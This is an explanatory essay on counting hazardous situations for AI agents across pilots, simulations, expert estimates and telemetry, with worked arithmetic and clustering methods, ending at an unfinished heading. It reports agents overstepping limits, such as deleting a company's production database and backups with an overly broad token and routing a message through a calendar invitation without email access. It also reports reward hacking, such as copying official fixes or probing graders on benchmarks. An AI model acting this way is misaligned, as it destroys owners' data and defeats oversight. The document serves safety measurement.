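# Defining Hazardous Situations for AI Agents Consistently Before and After Launch

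## Hazard counts and why different sources disagree

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, such as by running code, sending messages or changing files. An agent may already have acted on a mistake that, in a chatbot, would only have produced a wrong answer. Developers therefore want to know how often an agent will be in a position to do serious damage. They estimate this before launch from trials, simulations and expert judgment, and after launch they can count the actual cases. The figures are comparable only if they count the same thing in the same way, and usually they don't.

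### Agents, tool calls and hazardous situations

The definition of an agent given above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models. The study treats the tool call as the building block of an agent's behaviour. A tool call is one request by an agent to one tool, such as a request to run a shell command or send an email. A session is all the steps an agent takes on one continuous piece of work, and may include a single tool call or several hundred.

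On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to the founder, as reported in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, this took nine seconds and one call to the company's cloud provider. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it then used an access token that was intended for a limited function but in practice had broad permissions.

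A hazardous situation is a point at which an available action could cause serious harm, whether or not the agent takes it. PocketOS was in one as soon as the agent could reach a token that could delete live data, and would have been even if the agent had stopped to ask. A hazardous action is one the agent takes or attempts that could cause such harm. Here, the action was the deletion call, and the harm was the loss of bookings and customer records. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI failures, classes the case as an incident because the harm was real and not just potential.

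Counting only harms is a poor way to measure hazards because harms are rare and depend a good deal on luck. A law professor in Chicago asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and it deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files from Dropbox. PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as its data, so one deletion erased both. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which Claude queued deletions that would have terminated training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran, so a count of harms would omit that session.

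Counting hazardous actions is better, but how often an agent takes them depends on the model, so the count may change with the next model. How often an agent has the opportunity to take them depends more on the work people give it and the permissions they grant. A developer needs to know whether a given figure is a count of actions or of opportunities.

Many of these opportunities look ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples in which nobody intends harm. In one, a user asks the company's coding agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent starts to delete the copies on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In the other, a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", and it finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it, though that job might belong to someone else.

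### Where the numbers come from

A pilot is a limited trial before launch in which real people give the agent real work. Its records are the closest thing to actual use that a developer has at that stage. But pilots are small, and their users are often the developer's own staff, who may be more careful than customers or do different work. A small pilot can easily miss rare situations. If a situation arises in one session in 10,000, there is about a two-in-three chance that it will never occur in a pilot of 4,000 sessions.

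In a simulation, the agent works in an artificial environment where a deletion destroys no real data. Some developers write the scenarios by hand, and others replay real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the replies. For agents, they used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to forecast.

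The choice of scenarios can affect hazard counts more than any other factor. OpenAI also tests its models on prompts selected because they had caused failures before, and on those GPT-5.1 failed in the category "hate" 15.9% of the time. Williams and colleagues found 38 such replies per 100,000 in real traffic. The gap of about 400 times is expected because the hard prompts are meant to stress the model. Their failure rate does not measure prevalence, the share of all units that belong to a category.

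Expert estimates come from people who know the work, such as engineers who run cloud systems and can judge how often a task would give an agent access to someone else's data. They can cover situations too rare to appear in any pilot. A developer who later doubts a pilot figure can reread the sessions, but expert estimates have no such record. An estimate of "about one task in 200" may rest only on what the expert took "task" and "dangerous" to mean at the time.

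Telemetry records what an agent does in real use after launch. It provides more data than the other sources, but it has gaps. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' software and judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It could not reliably link those calls into sessions, and it could not always tell real actions from tests. Several of the riskiest groups of calls appeared to be security evaluations.

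Telemetry can also mislead because of which sessions a developer selects from it. In its post on auto mode as the default, Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review. It scored harm from 0 (such as a reversible change to a scratch file) to 10, with deleting rows from a production database at 7. Where users approved each action by hand, 6.3% of the graded sessions contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for. Because only flagged sessions were graded, this figure is useful for comparing one way of working with another but is not a rate for all use.

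### An invented example

Suppose a developer is building a cloud-operations agent. It starts and stops servers, moves files and clears out storage that nobody needs any more. The hazard is that it could delete data it has no authority to delete, because the data belong to another team, for instance. The developer has a figure from each source:

| Source | Flagged | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
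| Pilot | 12 | 4,000 sessions | 0.3% |
| Simulation | 90 | 1,500 episodes | 6% |
| Experts | 1 (estimate) | 200 tasks | 0.5% |
| Telemetry | 40 | 100,000 tool calls | 0.04% |

The highest share is 150 times the lowest. Even the shares from the pilot and the telemetry, which both record real work by real users, differ by a factor of 7.5.

### What the counts are for

One use of hazard counts is to forecast wrongful deletions. The expected number is the number of sessions, times the share that contain a hazardous situation, times the chance that the agent then deletes. Suppose customers run a million sessions a year and the agent deletes wrongly in one hazardous situation out of 100. The pilot's share gives a forecast of 3,000 hazardous situations and 30 wrongful deletions. The telemetry share, if someone misreads it as a share of sessions, gives 400 hazardous situations and 4 wrongful deletions.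 A company might well launch the agent based on the second forecast but not the first.

Forecasts of this kind can be accurate enough to be worth making. OpenAI's replay method counts misbehaviour, which is closer to hazardous actions than to hazardous situations, but the same logic applies to situations. The researchers fix the measuring procedure, publish the expected rate, and run the same procedure on real traffic after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though some errors were far larger. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of that error to differences between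 the simulated and live environments. Because they had kept the measuring procedure fixed, they could at least look for the cause there.

The other use is in training. If hazardous situations turn up in three sessions per 1,000, an agent trained on a representative sample of its future work will see very few of them. Developers therefore add more, and in the example hazardous sessions make up 6% of the training set. Hazards are then far more common in training than in real work, so the agent may learn to balk at routine deletions.

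The standard remedy is the importance weight, a number that sets how much each training case counts. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, define it for a category $y$ as

$$\omega_y = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

where, in the present setting, $q(y)$ is the category's share in deployment and $p(y)$ its share in training. The justification takes one line. Assume that cases within a category look alike in both places, so that only the shares differ. Then the probability of meeting a particular case $x$ of category $y$ in deployment is

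$$q(x,y) = p(x \mid y)\,q(y) = p(x,y)\,\omega_y$$

and any average over deployment equals a weighted average over the training set. The assumption deserves some suspicion. If the hazardous sessions in training are tidy, obvious traps and the ones in real use are muddled requests to clean something up, no weight will repair the difference.

The weight for hazardous sessions is 0.003 / 0.06 = 0.05 with the pilot's figure and 0.0004 / 0.06, or about 0.0067, with the telemetry figure taken at face value. It is 0.083 with the experts' figure and 1, meaning no correction, with the simulator's. In a training set of 1,000 sessions, the 60 hazardous ones would together count as much as 3 unweighted sessions under the pilot's weight and 0.4 of a session under the telemetry weight.

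The developer assembled the training set and can count $p(y)$ exactly if its labels are right, so the uncertainty is in $q(y)$. If the estimate of $q(y)$ is 7.5 times too low, the weight is also 7.5 times too low. Checking the weight for harmless sessions would not reveal the error, because that weight barely changes, from 1.061 with the pilot's figure to 1.063 with the telemetry figure. Given what is at stake, a developer may decide to multiply the weight for hazardous sessions so that they count for more than their share, but it helps to know the original weight first.

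Sampling noise in estimated weights also affects the results that depend on them. Li and colleagues fed estimated weights into a procedure that outputs a set of possible answers, which should include the true one 90% of the time. With only 100 cases from each side, the sets included it less often than that, although the estimated weights were right on average. More data fixes this kind of error, but not a mismatch in what people counted.

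### Why the four figures might disagree

Chance can explain only a little of the spread between the estimates. If the flagged cases are independent, the pilot's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 0.52%, which barely includes the experts' estimate. The telemetry interval, about 0.03% to 0.05%, is well below the pilot's, and the simulator's 6% is far above all the other estimates.

The difference in units is a likely cause of the disagreement. The pilot team counted sessions, while the telemetry team counted tool calls, and one session may contain hundreds of calls.

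The categories may also differ, even when they share a name. The pilot team might have counted hazardous actions, flagging a session only when the agent attempted a deletion, while the simulator's designers counted hazardous situations, flagging every episode in which the agent had permission to delete something. The experts might have had any destructive mistake in mind, including shutting down a server that someone still needed.

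Reviewers who use the same definition of a hazard category can still produce quite different totals, because they may judge borderline cases differently. Suppose a user says "delete my old backups" and the agent picks a folder whose name nearly matches. One reviewer might count the folder as data the agent has no authority to delete, while another might do so only if it turns out to be someone else's.

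Counts also depend on the classifier, the procedure that assigns the labels, which is usually a language model with a written prompt. Classifiers make mistakes, and when the category is this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true cases.

Definitions and classifiers also change over time. When a team rewrites the grader's prompt or switches to a newer grader model, the next month's count changes even though the agent's behavior hasn't. When Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5 with its successors on the hard prompts, they used recomputed GPT-5 failure rates because the graders had changed since OpenAI first published those rates.

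Finally, the conditions in which the agent is used may really differ between sources. Pilot users might have used the agent on messy shared storage while most customers keep each team's data apart, or customers might be granting broader permissions every month. Real use does shift like this. In OpenAI's data, the typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between one model and the next, though changes to the model's instructions during those weeks make the comparison less reliable. Of the possible reasons for the disagreement, only a real difference of this sort is information about risk. It could account for all of the factor of 7.5 between pilot and telemetry or none of it, and we can't tell which from the four shares alone.

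## Choosing what to count and what to divide by

The pilot and telemetry rates may differ by a factor of 7.5 only because one team divided by sessions and the other by tool calls. The teams may also have counted different events, because an agent's logs mix dangerous situations with dangerous actions and actual damage.

### Situation, action and harm

In the clean-up of old branches, the hazardous situation began once the agent had both a vague request and permission to delete the remote copies. The hazardous action was issuing the delete command, which counts even if the command is blocked. The harm would have been lost work, but Anthropic notes that the automatic check in Claude Code, its coding agent, would block such a command.

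Actions are the easiest of the three to find, since each one leaves a line in the log. A situation may leave no trace if the agent behaves well. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that 12% of Claude Code's stops were to ask for missing credentials or access and 11% were to get approval before acting. Some of those stops probably happened in hazardous situations, but anyone searching the logs for dangerous commands would miss them. If an agent acts badly in 5% of hazardous situations, a search for bad actions misses the other 95%.

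A tool's name is a poor guide to whether a call is hazardous. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on agents that run on small language models, sorts calls into four risk tiers by how reversible they are and how far their effects reach. The tier depends on the call's arguments as well as the tool, so two bulk deletes made with the same tool can fall into different tiers if one is narrowly filtered and the other is unfiltered.

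Whether a hazardous action causes harm depends on conditions the agent may not know about. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure against agents' mistakes, scores types of action from 0 to 1 for irreversibility. A deletion scores 0.70 if there is a restore path and 1.00 if it is permanent. Writing to a file scores 0.10 if the file is under version control and 0.60 if it isn't. These are defaults set by judgment, and under the proposal each company is to override them where its backups or approval steps warrant different scores.

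Harm also needs a different kind of check. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) tested agents on repairing broken computer infrastructure. It used a language model to look for dangerous commands in the logs, and separately inspected the machines afterwards to see, for example, whether the original data had survived. A failed inspection establishes that something is wrong, while someone still has to review a flagged command. In one task, some agents repaired the assigned fault but left another machine unreachable.

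Reviewers should label a situation by what was true at that point and ignore how the session ended. Otherwise the same request will count as hazardous only when the backup fails.

### How the rates fit together

Let $\pi_s$ be the prevalence of situation $s$, here the share of sessions in which it arises, and let $a_s$ be the chance that the agent takes a hazardous action once it is there. The rate of hazardous actions is

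$$r = \sum_s \pi_s\, a_s$$

Sessions without a hazardous situation add nothing to the sum, because the agent can take a hazardous action only in such a situation. If each session contains at most one hazardous situation, the formula gives the exact share of sessions with a hazardous action. If some sessions contain several, it gives the number of situations in which the agent takes a hazardous action divided by the number of sessions, which is a little higher than that share.

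Suppose one kind of situation arises in 0.4% of sessions and the agent acts badly in 5% of those sessions. The action rate is 0.4% × 5% = 0.02%, or one session in 5,000. A safer model that acts badly in 2.5% of these situations halves the action rate to 0.01%. The situations still arise in 0.4% of sessions, because customers are giving the agent the same work with the same permissions.

Importance weights depend on how common the situation is in deployment. A developer who used the action rate instead would halve the weight after launching the safer model, then train the next model as though the situation had become rarer.

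A total over several situations can also hide what changed. Suppose there is a second situation, in which the agent could shut down a server that someone still needs. If it arises in 2% of sessions and the agent gets it wrong 1% of the time, it adds another 0.02%, for a total of 0.04%. If customers then move to shared storage and the first situation doubles to 0.8% of sessions, the total rises to 0.06%. Someone looking only at the total might conclude that the model had become more error-prone, even though its error rate in each situation stayed the same.

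The number of losses also depends on the chance that a hazardous action does damage. If that chance is 10%, then counting only the first situation, 100,000 sessions will contain about 400 hazardous situations, 20 hazardous actions and 2 losses. For two observed losses, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.2 to 7. For 400 situations, it runs from roughly 362 to 441. Situations therefore give a much steadier count, but finding them requires reading sessions in which nothing went wrong.

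### When the agent's conduct changes the situations

The value of $\pi_s$ depends on the agent as well as on customers and their work, because what the agent does early in a session affects which situations it reaches later.

In a reply to a US government request for information about agent security, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that has no access to email but finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An agent that reported the missing access and stopped would never have had to decide what to write in the invitation or who should receive it.

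The InfraBench tests contain a more destructive case. One task was to repair a database using its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes. Opening the database before copying that file can trigger an automatic clean-up that discards the records needed for the repair. Gao and colleagues found this kind of mistake, in which diagnosing the problem causes damage, in 13 of the 18 combinations of agent software and model tested. An agent that copies the file first can open the database without risking the only copy, so the same step in the same task can be hazardous for one agent and not for another.

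A model's behavior affects how often it gets into hazardous situations, which makes it harder to compare models from their own logs. For example, a new model might explore more widely and so get into hazardous situations in 0.8% of sessions instead of the old model's 0.4%, but act badly in 2.5% of those sessions instead of 5%. Both models would have the same action rate, 0.02% of all sessions, because the new one acts badly half as often in hazardous situations but gets into them twice as often.

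One remedy is to start both models from the same saved states. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how far an organisation can judge a change to an agent from existing logs. These logs show what the changed agent would do only until it first acts differently from the old one, which becomes more likely as runs get longer. The researchers tested two rules that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. They could not determine from a log of 7,200 runs whether either rule was acceptable, but they could for both after rerunning the affected cases from saved states.

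An easier precaution is to record whether each hazardous situation was there when the work began or arose from the agent's own steps. When forecasting for the next model, evaluators can reuse counts of the first kind with some confidence, but they need new runs to count the second kind.

### Choosing the unit

The same log can give very different percentages depending on whether you count actions, turns or sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It reports about four turns in a typical session, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does before the user's next message. It also reports an average of around 10 actions per turn, and sometimes more than 100, so a typical session has roughly 40 actions. If one of those 40 is hazardous, the hazard rate for that session is 2.5% by action, 25%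 by turn and 100% by session.

| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Records that nobody can link into sessions | Depends on how the agent divides up its work |
| Turn | Approvals and interruptions | Splits hazards that build up over several messages |
| Session | Comparing pilots, simulations and telemetry | Longer sessions contain more chances |
| Task | Expert estimates | Boundaries are hard to find in logs |
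| User | Estimating how many customers are exposed | Grows with the period covered |

The tool call is an unreliable unit because models can differ in how much they do in each one. Suppose a new model puts several commands into each call and finishes in 12 calls the work that took the old model 25. If the number of hazardous calls stays the same, their share roughly doubles, though customers are no worse off. A single call may also now mix a harmless deletion with a dangerous one.

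Sessions avoid that problem, but they can get longer. Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code turns (the 99.9th percentile) went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Longer sessions can raise the share containing a hazard even if the risk per minute of work stays the same. Teams should therefore report the average number of calls per session alongside any session rate. Teams also need a common rule for when a session ends, such as a fixed period without activity.

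A task is the natural unit for experts, who think in pieces of work, but software may record it differently. Anthropic notes in its economic statistics that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller requests, which Anthropic's method labels as distinct tasks. The method would therefore record several tasks when a programmer fixes one bug, which she would consider a single task. Comparing experts' "per task" rates with such data would repeat the mistake of comparing sessions with calls.

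A rate per user needs a time period as well as a definition. If 0.4% of sessions are hazardous and sessions are independent, someone who runs 250 sessions a year has a 63% chance of meeting at least one hazard that year, while someone who runs ten has a 4% chance. The agent is equally dangerous in both cases, and the chances differ only because one person uses it more.

The session is the best main unit for most comparisons a developer wants to make. Pilots and simulations already come in sessions or something close to them, and a session keeps together the request, the permissions and the steps that made an action dangerous. Storing a label for each call, with a session identifier, is worthwhile because analysts can then count by call or by session. They cannot recover call-level labels from a file that marks only whole sessions.

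### Converting the invented telemetry

The cloud-operations agent had 40 flagged calls out of 100,000, or 0.04%. At an average of 25 calls a session, 100,000 calls are 4,000 sessions, the same number as in the pilot. Multiplying 0.04% by 25 gives the correct share of hazardous sessions, 1%, only if every flagged call comes from a different session.

Flagged calls tend to come in bunches. An agent that fails to delete a folder may try again with another command, or work through several folders that belong to the same team. Suppose the developer links the calls and finds the 40 flags in 16 sessions, or 2.5 to a session. The conversion is

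$$\text{session share} = \text{call share} \times \frac{\text{calls per session}}{\text{flagged calls per flagged session}}$$

which gives 0.04% × 25 / 2.5 = 0.40%. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 16 out of 4,000 is 0.40%.

The pilot's figure was 12 out of 4,000, or 0.30%. If the true rates were identical, chance would produce a difference of four sessions or more over half the time. So changing the unit removes nearly all of the factor of 7.5, provided that both teams flagged the same kind of event. The forecast for a million sessions rises from 400 hazardous sessions to 4,000. In the training set where hazardous sessions make up 6%, their importance weight becomes 0.004 / 0.06, or about 0.067, compared with 0.05 using the pilot's rate.

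The bunching also makes the estimate less certain. The standard error would be about 16% of the estimate with forty independent cases, but it is 25% with sixteen, so the interval for the telemetry in the original comparison was too narrow.

The simulator's figure stays at 6% because each episode was already a session. Its excess must come from something else, most likely the choice of scenarios.

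### The same arithmetic in InfraBench

The InfraBench audit shows the effect in real logs. Gao and colleagues gave 18 combinations of agent software and model three attempts at each of 12 repair tasks, and had action logs for 515 of those attempts. Of the 16,511 commands in the logs, 27 (0.16%) were flagged. These came from 16 attempts, or 3.1% of those with logs. Dividing about 32 commands per attempt by 1.7 flags per flagged attempt, as in the conversion formula, gives the full 19-fold difference between the two rates.

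Using a still larger unit raises the figure again, to 56%, because 10 of the 18 combinations had at least one flag. All three percentages come from the same 27 commands.

In 22 of the 27 cases, the agent was exploring the test's own grading system, and 19 of those came from the database repair task. Only three commands were destructive file operations, such as deleting live copies of a database's data, and two more switched off a security protection far more broadly than the job required. A developer interested only in these five would get a rate of 0.03% of commands, about a fifth of the headline figure.

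The denominator is also doubtful. The audit kept its positive findings but no complete record of the commands that the reviewing model cleared, so an unflagged command may have passed review or never been reviewed. Gao and colleagues warn that the counts are audit evidence, not a calibrated risk rate. Missing logs further weaken the comparison between models. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both had no flags, but Fable 5 had 36 logged attempts and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had one.

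Products that review commands as they run can have a similar gap. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that its classifier reviews only a small share of the agent's actions, because lists of permitted commands and sandboxing (running commands where they can't affect the wider system) cover many of the rest. If a classifier reviews 2,000 calls out of 100,000 and flags 40, it has flagged 2% of the calls it reviewed and 0.04% of all calls. The second figure is a prevalence only if the other 98,000 calls contain no hazards, which could be tested by reviewing a random sample of them.

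### Anthropic's study of calls and sessions

Anthropic's February 2026 study, the largest public attempt to measure how risky agents' work is, had to use both tool calls and sessions as units. It analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API (the interface through which customers' own software uses Anthropic's models) alongside whole sessions from Claude Code. The API sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but contains only isolated calls. The sessions all come from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

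Claude rated each API call in its context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. The researchers set no fixed criteria for the scores in between and relied on Claude's general judgment, so that it could account for dangers they had not foreseen. They acknowledge that the scores are therefore better for comparing actions than for measuring any one of them. A developer who counted calls scoring above 7 before and after launch could not assume that a 7 represented the same level of risk both times.

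They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Planting back doors to steal access keys averaged 6.0, though this may well have been a security test. Such averages help show where risk lies but can hide rare hazards. If a group holds 990 calls rated 3 and ten rated 10, its mean is 3.07. To protect privacy, they excluded groups with too few distinct calls or customers.

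Claude judged 0.8% of actions, some 8,000 calls, to be irreversible. Irreversible actions come closer to a countable category, but their share is still not a hazard rate. An email to a customer cannot be undone, but it is usually what the user wanted. An agent could also cause serious harm through a reversible action, such as wrongly shutting down a hospital's or bank's server, even if the owner restarts it ten minutes later.

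Anthropic published its classification prompts, definitions and validation in an appendix. Privacy rules kept its staff from reading customers' records, so it checked the labels against internal data where it could. It also let Claude label a feature "not inferable". In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved in a call, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human oversight as upper bounds, including its finding that 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop.

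Because the researchers had whole sessions, they could choose a unit to fit each question. They measured automatic approval by session, and it rose from about 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. They measured interruptions by turn, and these rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. If they had looked only at approvals, experienced users would have seemed simply to be paying less attention.

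The conversion that worked for the cloud agent can't be done for the API data, because the calls aren't linked to one another and 8,000 irreversible calls could have come from 8,000 sessions or 800. Sampling by call also overrepresents long tasks, as Anthropic points out. If 90 sessions had 5 calls each and 10 sessions had 205, the average would again be 25 calls a session, but the ten long sessions would supply 82% of the calls. A hazard found mainly in short sessions, such as an assistant sending one email to the wrong client, would look much rarer in a sample of calls than in a sample of sessions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in the study, but its share of sessions could be well below that.

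Where sessions are linked, an analyst can correct for the tilt towards long sessions by weighting each call by one divided by the number of calls in its session. A developer with unlinked telemetry can instead express the pilot's rate per call, because the pilot's logs are complete. If the 12 hazardous sessions in the cloud agent's pilot contained 30 flagged calls, out of 100,000 calls in the whole pilot, the pilot's rate would be 0.03% of calls, compared with 0.04% in the telemetry. Both rates then use the same unit, but they still give more weight to long sessions and don't measure how many customers encountered a hazard.

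## Finding candidate situations by clustering logs

A developer who has chosen the session as the unit still has to decide which situations to look for. Engineers can list the dangers they already know, such as deleting another team's data, but agents also get into dangerous situations that nobody listed. One way to find these is to have software sort thousands of logs into clusters of similar records, which people then read. Clustering is useful for discovering hazards, but it is a poor way to count them because the clusters change with the data and the settings, and sometimes from one run to the next.

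### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff having to read their conversations. The system samples conversations and extracts attributes from each one. It computes some directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a language model answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user was asking for overall. The answer is a summary of at most two sentences, without names or other personal details.

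Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so each summary becomes a point in space with related summaries nearby. Clio groups the points using k-means. This algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make

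$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert v_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $v_i$ is the embedding of summary $i$ and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the centres. The analyst chooses $k$, which can run into the thousands.

Claude then names each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the name fits the members and distinguishes them from their neighbours. Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Claude also builds a hierarchy. It proposes broader groups, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting group and renames the groups to match their contents. It repeats this until the top level is short enough to read.

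To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Analysts see only the remaining clusters. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a developer could afford to run a similar system often.

### How accurate it was

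The main test used 19,476 synthetic chats that Claude wrote on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio formed its own small clusters, then matched each one to one of the 20 topics, which the researchers supplied. It placed 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of chats about 18 worrying topics, such as making illegal drugs, it placed 84% correctly. The researchers attribute some of the drop to overlapping topics and to Claude's evasiveness about such material.

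These results are from 2024 and cover conversations sorted into broad topics like financial planning, so they don't show how well the method would sort an agent's tool calls by hazard. A 6% error rate matters little when ranking popular topics, but it is 20 times the share of hazardous sessions in the cloud agent's pilot.

Tamkin and colleagues also checked real conversations by hand. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate, and the main fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics. Agents' sessions are often long and mix several jobs, so their summaries could well leave out requests more often.

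### Using clusters to check a classifier

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations on Claude.ai. Claude rated 500,000 randomly sampled conversations for concern on a scale from 1 to 5. For each cluster, the researchers compared the average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, which means each measure accounts for only about half of the variation in the other.

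The clusters where they differed pointed to possible errors. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details, which also appear in attempts to track someone. They also flagged harmless questions about network programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

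The researchers treated the concern scores as correct for this comparison, but the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings in the hand check of 200 conversations, so some divergences may be errors in the scores. A cluster's average concern score can also hide a rare danger, as the average risk scores for tool calls can.

### Tools for agent logs

Anthropic's study of agents used a privacy-preserving tool to group tool calls in much the same way. Other researchers have built tools specifically for finding unexpected behaviour in agent logs. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) starts from a case that an ordinary classifier missed. On SWE-bench, a test of whether agents can fix known software bugs, some agents looked through the project's version history and copied the official fix. Claude Opus 4.6 classified one of these commands as routine, and flagged the problem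 only after the researchers gave it a report describing the trick.

Hodoscope summarises each tool call without the details of the particular project, embeds the summaries and plots them on a two-dimensional map. It then compares groups of logs, such as those from different models. For group $g$ and a point $p$ on the map, it computes

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

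where $\hat{f}_g$ is the density of the group's actions and $K$ is the number of groups. A high value means that the action is common in this group and less so in the others, and people review those areas first.

In logs from a model called iQuest-Coder, only 79 of 4,006 actions searched the version history, but they formed a visible patch on the map. A reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach a confirmed case after 3 actions on average, compared with 29 in random order. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the density comparison with a more conventional clustering method, reaching a confirmed case took 87 actions. That method beat random order on the two other sets of logs they tried, so clustering can help, but it is unreliable for finding rare actions.

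The tool also found a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The original code was still in the version history. After the maintainers fixed this, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

Hodoscope works by comparing groups, so a hazard that is equally common in all of them will not stand out. The developer of the cloud agent might compare customers who share storage between teams with customers who keep it separate. Even then, deleting your own folder and deleting someone else's can look like the same action unless the summaries record who owns the folder.

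### Why a cluster is a poor category to count

Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked well even though conversations form a continuum without clear divisions. Where the algorithm puts a boundary depends on the rest of the data. Suppose ten clean-up tasks are scored from 0 to 9 for how much they delete, one at each score, and k-means divides them into two groups. The centres are 2 and 7, and the boundary is halfway between them at 4.5. If ten more tasks are added, all scoring 9, the centres move to 2.5 and about 8.6, and the boundary moves to about 5.5. The task that scored 5 moves from the "large deletions" group to the "small deletions" group, though nothing about it has changed.

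The size of a cluster also depends on the number of clusters, $k$. With a larger $k$, a cluster of storage clean-ups might split into one for old backups and one for temporary files, so its count would fall even if the agents' behaviour had not changed. Anthropic does not publish the values of $k$ it uses for Clio because they could reveal how much coordinated abuse would escape notice. Several clusters may also describe the same behaviour, so the size of one can understate how common that behaviour is.

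The most serious problem with clustering logs to find hazards is that clusters tend to group sessions by the subject of the work. K-means might put 600 of the cloud agent's 4,000 pilot sessions in a cluster named "delete unused storage", including 9 of the 12 hazardous ones. Anyone who used the cluster's size to estimate how often the hazard occurs would report 15% of sessions instead of 0.3%, and would still miss the three hazardous sessions in other clusters. Summaries that omit names could make this worse by leaving out whose data the agent was about to delete.

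*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in automatic methods tested on software records such as code and bug reports. CLIMB, a tool that clusters embeddings before a language model writes the categories, matched the quality of experts' categories where the wording of the records made the category plain, but tended to do worse where the category required technical inference. Judging whether an agent has the authority to delete a folder often requires inference too.

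A developer can reduce the problem by writing summaries that answer "What could the agent have damaged at this point, and who owned it?" instead of what the user wanted. Clustering will then group different sessions together.

Clustering can miss rare situations. Clio's minimum sizes remove small clusters, where an unusual hazard would be. Anthropic drops those minimums when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. But Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is still not useful for finding something like a single case of extreme misuse. If a situation arises in one session in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 sessions contains about ten cases. With clusters averaging 100 sessions, those ten may end up inside a larger cluster about something else.

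Analysts can also discard rare cases by hand. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which agents decide whether to grant people access. Clustering 98 of their answers produced a group of 58, a group of 37 and three single-answer clusters, which the paper treats as negligible. That may be reasonable when looking for the main patterns, but 3 out of 98 is about ten times the share of hazardous sessions in the cloud agent's pilot.

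Screening the logs before clustering them helps. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics or voting and ran Clio only on those. The cloud agent's developer could keep only sessions in which the agent was able to delete something. If 500 of the 4,000 pilot sessions pass the screen, the 12 hazardous ones make up 2.4% of the sessions left to cluster and are more likely to form a visible group, although their prevalence is still 12 out of 4,000.

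### Whether the same clusters come back

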